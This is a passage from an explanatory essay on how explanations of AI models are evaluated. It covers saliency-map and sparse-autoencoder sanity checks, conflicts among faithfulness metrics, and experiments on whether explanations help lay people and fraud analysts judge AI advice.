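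Retraining removes the unfamiliarity, but the new network is not the one the map explains. If someone removes the marker from every film in the example above, a new network will learn to use the colors instead. Its accuracy will hardly fall, so the map will get a poor score even though the original network responded to the marker. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend removing more and more of the input and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show that the last of several redundant features had gone.

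*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) describes a worse problem. A map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all its information about the model. In the paper's simplest example, every input consists of two random bits, and the correct label is always the first bit. A faithful map highlights whichever bit the model relies on. Replacing all such maps with one that always highlights the first bit improves the score, because removing that bit removes all information about the label, but the new map reveals nothing about the model.

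Blurring heat maps has a similar effect when the images are real photographs. A blur filter does not use the network, so it cannot add information about the network to a map. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing filter did so in 74, though some of the differences were small. The likely reason is the shape of the deleted regions. After Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network scored 71 percent. After they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, it scored 28 percent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted regions may also explain part of those methods' success. A fairer control for a smooth heat map would be a random patch of similar shape.

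### Randomizing the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. If a heat map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step. In a second test, they trained networks on small images of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95 percent of the training labels but could only guess on new images.

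Gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and its combination with GradCAM barely changed when the weights became random. With integrated gradients, the new maps soon had no correlation with the originals when positive and negative values were counted separately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. Someone who judged by eye could have accepted a map of a largely random network as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that traces sharp changes in brightness without any model, produces very similar pictures.

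This result was important because it showed that some popular maps could not help anyone debug a network. But the test can only reject methods. A program that converted a network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, since the pattern would change with the weights.

Failing the test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seemed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used images containing two objects and a network trained to label only one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map looked quite different from the one it produced for a random network, so the method passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a map of the outlines will often look like a map of what matters to the network, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

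### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). People usually grade the verbal descriptions of SAE features with an *auto-interpretability* score. A language model reads a feature's description and predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score measures the accuracy of these predictions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They report that the automated interpretability scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a high score is not evidence that a feature reflects something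 learned.

The descriptions of the random network's features may well have been faithful, however, to a network that did very little. A random network still passes along which word it is processing, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual representation, the scores fell to about chance. Counting how many different words activated each feature distinguished trained networks from random ones better than the scores did. Features responded to a wider range of words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones.

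*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives a more favorable picture. It compares SAEs trained on two versions of a billion-parameter model, one trained and one untrained. SAEs on the trained version scored only slightly higher on auto-interpretability, but much higher on most tests that use known labels, such as whether a few features can identify a given concept. On one test, SAEs on the untrained version scored higher. *SAEBench* also cautions that the comparison can be misleading, because some of the SAEs' advantage comes from the underlying model. A simple classifier that reads the raw activations, without any SAE, is right 94 percent of the time on the trained model and 84 percent on the untrained one.

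*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by keeping the trained model and randomizing parts of the SAE. These partly randomized SAEs scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language.

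The baselines are less random than these figures suggest. The baseline that did best on descriptions starts with random feature directions but lets them move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Within this limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

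A stricter baseline, which keeps the directions fixed, did clearly worse than a fully trained SAE on two tests. It explained 58 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 percent for the trained SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But both scored 0.70 on identifying concepts, so the study casts the most doubt on that test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

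Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. That is discouraging for auditors, who are often looking for something a model does rarely. The artificial features were independent of one another, though, unlike real ones. They describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. Lee and colleagues add that the concepts an SAE recovers depend on its training text, so a feature missing from one SAE might appear in another.

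### Disagreement among methods and among metrics

Evaluators need reliable metrics partly because explanation methods contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues said they had met such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that this leaves people with little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, and evaluators who saw only agreement would lose a useful warning.

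Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. In the model with two sufficient causes, occlusion correctly gives each feature a score of 0, because deleting either one alone changes nothing. SHAP is also correct to give each a score of 0.5, because it divides the total effect of having both features, compared with an input that has neither.

Metrics don't settle such disputes, because they also give conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using one four-feature model, one input and three attributions. The infidelity test deletes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

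| Attribution to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. The model's full score here is 20, and dividing every score by 20 to get probabilities would not change the rankings.

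### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices, which they write as a single formula, the *faithfulness functional*:

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = *A* over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; *s*) ].

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* the input and *s* the model's score. The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω count, meaning which altered inputs the test sets beside the original. The rule ℓ assesses each comparison by defining what response from the model speaks for the explanation. The operation *A* combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form, including these four:

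| Metric | Altered inputs | Response that favors the explanation | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The output moves by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | The output falls more for groups with higher total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features deleted | The output falls | One comparison |
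| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |

ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

They mainly argue that all these metrics test whether an explanation makes a true claim about the model, but that explanations rarely state their claim. The explanation "feature one" could mean that the output depends on feature one or that feature one is enough to produce it. In the model with two sufficient causes, only the second claim is true. The explanation therefore correctly gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, which tests the first claim, and the best possible score for sufficiency, which tests the second.

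On this view, the evaluator has to decide which claim matters and justify the choice from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues name three sources of justification: what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves. The purchasing committee wants to know whether the flags will be reliable on its own films. Those films would have neither Mount Sinai's marker nor the inverted colors of that hospital's scanners, so the test should replace both together with the local marker and normal colors instead of a gray patch. That also keeps the altered films realistic. The committee should probably count how many flags change, because an average could hide a small group of patients for whom the classifier fails badly.

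This answers the charge that the metrics contradict one another, but it also means that no metric can stand alone, because the reasons for choosing one come from outside the mathematics. The functional itself rules out very little. Its formal conditions would allow even a metric that rewarded explanations for naming features whose deletion leaves the output unchanged, the opposite of what comprehensiveness rewards. In Shanklin and colleagues' case study of the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants, the setting supported one choice of comparison and left another unresolved. A supplier could exploit that freedom by computing several metrics and then justifying the most flattering one, so a buyer would do well to settle the choices before seeing any scores.

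Once the choices are fixed, a good score supports a limited conclusion. A supplier might report, for example, that on 500 films from the buyer's hospital, replacing the highlighted region with ordinary background lowered the classifier's score by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.05 for a random patch of the same size and shape. The committee could then conclude that, on similar films, replacing the regions the heat maps highlight lowers this classifier's score more, on average, than replacing random patches. It would still not know whether the maps had missed a second shortcut, or whether looking at them would help anyone make a better decision.

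## Experiments with simplified tasks and lay participants

Researchers need to run experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps them make better decisions. Most researchers use simplified tasks and recruit members of the public online. A few studies have checked whether these easier tests identify the explanations that help people make decisions.

### Judging the fat content of meals

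Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients, with 75 percent accuracy. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Either kind could expose a mistake. For example, the "similar" meals shown for a plate of churros with chocolate were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

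In the prediction task, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. In both tasks, the explanations were similar meals for half of each person's questions and ingredient lists for the other half.

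| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction | Share of participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision | Share of participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
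| Decision | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants trusted and preferred the similar meals in the prediction task, but the ingredient lists in the decision task. Yet they were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredient lists. This difference did not show up in the prediction scores, which were tied. Preferences in the prediction task happened to favor the explanation that was better for catching mistakes, but a researcher who had run only that task could not have known this.

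Since the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was about the same with both explanations. A person who loses far more by accepting bad advice than by rejecting good advice should still choose the explanation that shows similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort. Participants have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge a meal without looking at the explanation. A third study gives this idea some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely. The evidence is weak, though, because the study was small and its participants differed from those in the earlier studies.

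The decision task also suggests that explanations can help. Accuracy was 46 percent without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendations, and 74 percent with recommendations and explanations. The six-point gain from explanations is less certain than its reported p-value of 0.02 implies, because the analysis treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and found the same main effects. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

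### Predicting what a model will do

Prediction tests can also overstate how well people understand a model. A LIME explanation normally includes the model's estimated probability for the answer, so a participant asked to predict the output can find it in the explanation. Hase and Bansal designed a stricter test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Participants first predicted a model's outputs after studying examples without explanations. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In another version, they saw an input and its output and predicted what the model would do with an edited copy of the input. The model was wrong on half the cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the right answers.

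Hase and Bansal tested LIME, rules called Anchors, comparisons with a typical example (a "prototype"), step-by-step edits to the input that changed the output, and a combination of all four. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not quite lay people. They gave 2,166 responses about two models, one that labeled film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000.

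The two clearest improvements came from LIME, which raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71 percent, and prototypes, which raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. But Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them statistically significant. The study could also have missed real benefits, since the margin of error was typically about ten points either way.

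Some of the explanations gave a sufficient condition for the model's label but no information about what would happen without it. In one failure, the model called a review positive, and the Anchor explanation was that it would nearly always do so when the word "bittersweet" was present. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the label changed to negative.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, but on the census records they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but this result doesn't justify using them in place of a test.

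### A transparent model and its mistakes

A person may learn to predict a model's outputs well and still fail to notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions compared across conditions were almost all identical, so differences in behavior could come only from how the experimenters presented the model.

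In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at predicting the model's output. For ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following the predictions more closely would have made them more accurate.

One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

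In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Predicting the model's high price might also have pulled people's own estimates upward. The fourth experiment therefore dropped the prediction step and warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but with it there was no significant difference. This is good evidence that the formula drew attention away from the apartment, and that the prediction step was not needed for the effect.

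Predicting a model and detecting its errors are different tasks, so people can do well at one and poorly at the other. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output and *y* the right answer. Predicting the model means working out *f*(*x*), while detecting an error means recognizing that *f*(*x*) differs from *y*. Someone deciding whether to accept an output can already see *f*(*x*) but lacks evidence about *y*.

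Being able to predict a model's output is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for noticing that the output is wrong. A participant could calculate what the model would add for three bathrooms and still accept the price, because the formula doesn't show that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment. A radiologist who sees clear lungs can reject a pneumonia flag without knowing what triggered it. In Buçinca's experiments, participants predicted the AI's output equally well with both explanations, but were much better at catching its mistakes with one than with the other.

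Being able to predict a model's outputs is more useful to someone who must judge the model before seeing them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice it. The formula helped them find a weakness in the model, although it made participants worse at correcting the apartment's price. A hospital's purchasing committee is more like the researchers than the participants, since it can look for patients on whom a classifier is likely to fail. To do so, it would need to know something about pneumonia, as the researchers did about apartments.

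### Agreement with right and wrong advice

In many early experiments, explanations seemed to improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone in these studies was more accurate than people, whether they worked alone or with the AI. People could therefore raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often, as with Lai and Tan's heat maps.

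Their own experiments used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The participants were 1,626 crowd workers who judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For logic questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer, sometimes with one for the runner-up. About 100 people completed each condition.

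On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the words that supported the recommended label reached 88 percent. On all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence score alone. Even highlights chosen by a person didn't help, which fits the later reanalysis by Guo and colleagues that found little in these explanations for people to use.

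The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations reduced *under-reliance*, which is rejecting an AI's advice when it is right, but increased *over-reliance*, which is accepting the advice when it is wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

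Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two leading answers when its confidence was low. People agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The researchers point out that a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of many such experiments. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though people sometimes describe these as 370 studies. One experiment can produce several effect sizes because it can compare several conditions. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

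People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. That goes too far, because this part of the analysis compares different experiments with different tasks, and explanations could help on some tasks and do harm on others. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

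Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect size of −0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, knowing the subject may matter more for catching errors than any explanation the AI provides.

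### Language models that explain their answers

A language model's explanation usually consists of facts and arguments in support of its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. They answered difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI whose responses came from real products. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

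| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but still raised average accuracy slightly because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. Based on these figures, explanations would lower accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 30 percent of the time.

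Sources had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when they ignored the links, and they took about twice as long. These differences may be due to more careful people being more likely to click.

Some explanations accidentally exposed the AI's mistakes. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the numbers could see that the answer was wrong, without knowing anything about the model. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations contained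 contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest designing products to highlight inconsistencies for users.

Other recent work suggests people are poor at checking a model's written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a small study in which people looked for errors in chains of thought. Many found the text too long and repetitive to follow, and some checked individual steps with a web search instead.

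An explanation can still save time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a PDF. They worked more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy, when given either relevant passages from the document or an explanation by a language model. The explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's answers, while the passages made them so much less inclined that they tended to rely on the AI too little. Passages are probably the safer choice when a false answer would do serious harm, since they give the reader evidence to compare with the answer.

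The best form of help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations worked best for logic problems written in words, while scores on visual puzzles were highest with predicted probabilities. Explanations may suit logic problems because a reader can check each step of an argument against the text.

By October 2026 there were enough experiments on generative AI for another meta-analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with an effect size of 0.35.

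This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, because explanations often go together with other features of a study and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. We would also expect larger gains if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. To find out whether explanations help people judge the advice, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, as Kim and Bansal did.

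Over-reliance isn't always the main problem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and the benefit of its correct advice outweighed the harm from the wrong recommendations they accepted. The study tested the AI's assistance as a whole, so it doesn't show what explanations contributed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. Where people ignore good advice, an explanation that makes them more willing to accept it could be useful even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

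### The case for simplified tasks

Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow down research. This is a good reason to use lay participants instead of doctors, but a weaker reason to have those participants predict a model's output instead of making a decision. In their study, the prediction task took about seven minutes and cost $400 in participant payments, while the decision task took ten minutes and cost $565 despite having fewer participants. A researcher who has already recruited lay participants can usually afford to have them make decisions.

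A stronger argument for simplified tasks is that researchers can control them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent an apartment, hold the model's error constant and change only what people saw. Bansal and colleagues could choose questions on which people and the AI were equally accurate. Researchers can't arrange hospital patients that way, so a hospital study might show that a heat map failed but not why. The apartment experiments identified a likely cause and a remedy, which was to warn people about unusual cases.

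Simplified tasks can also isolate one part of a larger problem. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict for a given input and after a small change to it. Accuracy fell as the models required more operations. People can't use a formula they can't follow, so this sets a practical limit on how complex a model can be, though it doesn't show that shorter models lead to better decisions.

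Liao and colleagues recommend designing the simplified task around what the real user needs. A doctor deciding when to doubt an AI needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and asking participants to predict the model's outputs doesn't test this. They suggest asking participants whether the model is uncertain about a case. For the pneumonia classifier, a researcher could go further and ask participants to pick out which of its flags are wrong, with and without heat maps. This study would still be cheap to run, and it would measure something much closer to what the radiologist needs.

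Changing the task doesn't solve the problem of who takes part. Even Buçinca's decision task used online volunteers and a simulated AI, and the answers didn't affect anyone's diet. The study shows that two simplified experiments can disagree, but not that either one predicts what a dietitian would do. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may also be better at catching mistakes because they know more about the right answer, so a heat map that fails with crowd workers could still help a radiologist. It could also be redundant if the radiologist would have caught the same mistakes without it.

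## Experiments with professionals at their own work

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts give the most instructive evidence on whether explanations help professionals, because changes to the design led to a different conclusion.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

The analysts review orders for a large online retailer. A model scores each order's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82 percent of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3 percent. The analysts mostly handle the orders in between, using details such as the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

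In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 past orders with known outcomes, half of them fraudulent. For 200 orders the analysts saw only the data, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900 they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. The analysts could only approve or reject each order.

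With the data alone, the analysts were right 62 percent of the time. Adding the score reduced this to 51 percent, about the same as tossing a coin. Adding explanations as well raised it to between 57 and 60 percent. Jesus and colleagues credited the explanations with recovering some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but the original paper reports that it was not.

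### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe's team, which included Jesus, tested the three analysts again on orders they had not seen before. This time 15 percent were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they normally would. Each condition had 500 orders. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the card number.

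The team also changed the measure of success. Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but the retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from a blocked customer, and more from a large order than from a small one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. If *v* is the value of an order, then

lost revenue = [ Σ (β + δλ)*v* over blocked honest orders + Σ α*v* over approved fraudulent orders ] / Σ (1 + λ)*v* over all honest orders.

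Here λ is the customer's future spending as a multiple of the current order, which the team set at 3. β, set at 0.5, is the chance that a blocked customer abandons the purchase, and δ, set at 0.1, is the chance that the customer never returns. Approving a fraudulent order costs α times its value, with α set at 3. An honest $100 order is therefore worth $400 to the retailer, including $300 of future spending. Blocking it loses an average of $50 now and $30 later, while approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. With these costs, an analyst should block an order once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21 percent.

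The team counted every escalated order as a correct decision but added ten minutes to its decision time.

| What analysts saw | Lost revenue | Average time per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
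| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant. The score saved 28 seconds, mostly because analysts escalated fewer orders. At ten minutes per escalation, this accounts for about 22 of those seconds. SHAP and TreeInterpreter then slowed the analysts down by 16 and 14 seconds, and both differences were significant. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones, so there is no sign that the content of the real explanations helped.

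Analysts who saw LIME's explanations had the highest accuracy in the table but also lost the most revenue, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. They approved more orders, which is usually right when 85 percent are honest, but they caught less fraud than with the score alone. Approving every order would have been right about 85 percent of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions. It would also have lost about 13 percent of revenue if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value.

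The analysts' opinions were also a poor guide. With LIME, they rated the available information as high quality for 68 percent of orders, compared with 54 percent with the score alone, and said they were sure of their decision 36 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. Yet they escalated no fewer orders. In the first experiment, these analysts had liked LIME the least of the methods. The questions were different, but a company that chose an explanation method from these ratings could have made opposite decisions a year apart.

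### Reasons for the different results

The two experiments differ more in the effect of the score than in the effect of the explanations, although Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as a reversal of the earlier one. In both, adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to accuracy. But the score alone lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

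The fraud rate probably explains part of this. In the second experiment, analysts who saw the score approved 81 percent of orders, compared with 72 percent when they saw only the data. Approving more orders raises accuracy when most are honest, but not when half are fraudulent. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the first experiment analysts who saw the score also blocked more honest orders. The second experiment changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample size together, so it can't show how much each change mattered.

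The second experiment included only three analysts, though they were all the company had available for this work. Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same slowdown when they used statistical models to allow for differences in the analysts' speed. One unusual analyst is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but analysts elsewhere might respond differently.

The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the data first, then the score, then the explanations. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones, which used random features, last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations, which could be why the fake ones slowed them less than SHAP did. The novelty of the display might explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations arrived. Practice can't easily explain it, because practice should have made them faster.

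Some of the assumed costs were little better than guesses. The team had no data on how often a blocked customer abandons a purchase, so it assumed a 50% chance. It then recalculated lost revenue with many other combinations of costs, including penalties for missed fraud from one to six times the order's value, and never found a significant difference between conditions.

A more serious problem is that only about 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The evidence that SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down is therefore stronger than the evidence that explanations had no effect on revenue. A later simulation, which AIhub describes, gives some support to the conclusion about revenue. Researchers trained programs to detect fraud from the information that analysts see, including the explanations,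 to test whether that information was useful for the task. The results agreed with those from the analysts.

These results come only from orders on which the model was unsure. An explanation of an uncertain score may be of little use, and the results might differ for orders the model confidently rejects.

### Highlights that help people check

In interviews after the experiment, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the order data. They also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier orders. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they made no sense, while another carefully checked each one.

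*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a kind of help closer to what the analysts wanted. It focused on the task of editors and conference organizers who match scientific papers to reviewers. A model ranks possible reviewers by how similar their past work is to the paper, and a person makes the final choice. In one survey of people who did this job for language-technology conferences, 20 percent found the model's scores of little or no use.

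The experiment used 271 crowd workers rather than professionals, and news articles rather than scientific papers. Each worker read a news summary and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it came from. A model gave each article a similarity score. On the hard questions, where the articles covered similar events, the right article had the highest score only a third of the time.

Participants with only the scores answered 46.6 percent of the hard questions correctly. Those with SHAP highlights, which showed the words that raised or lowered the score, answered 35.2 percent correctly. A third method highlighted the article sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence. Participants who had it answered 58.6 percent correctly and took 33 seconds per question instead of 42. Most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including those whom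 the highlights had made less accurate.

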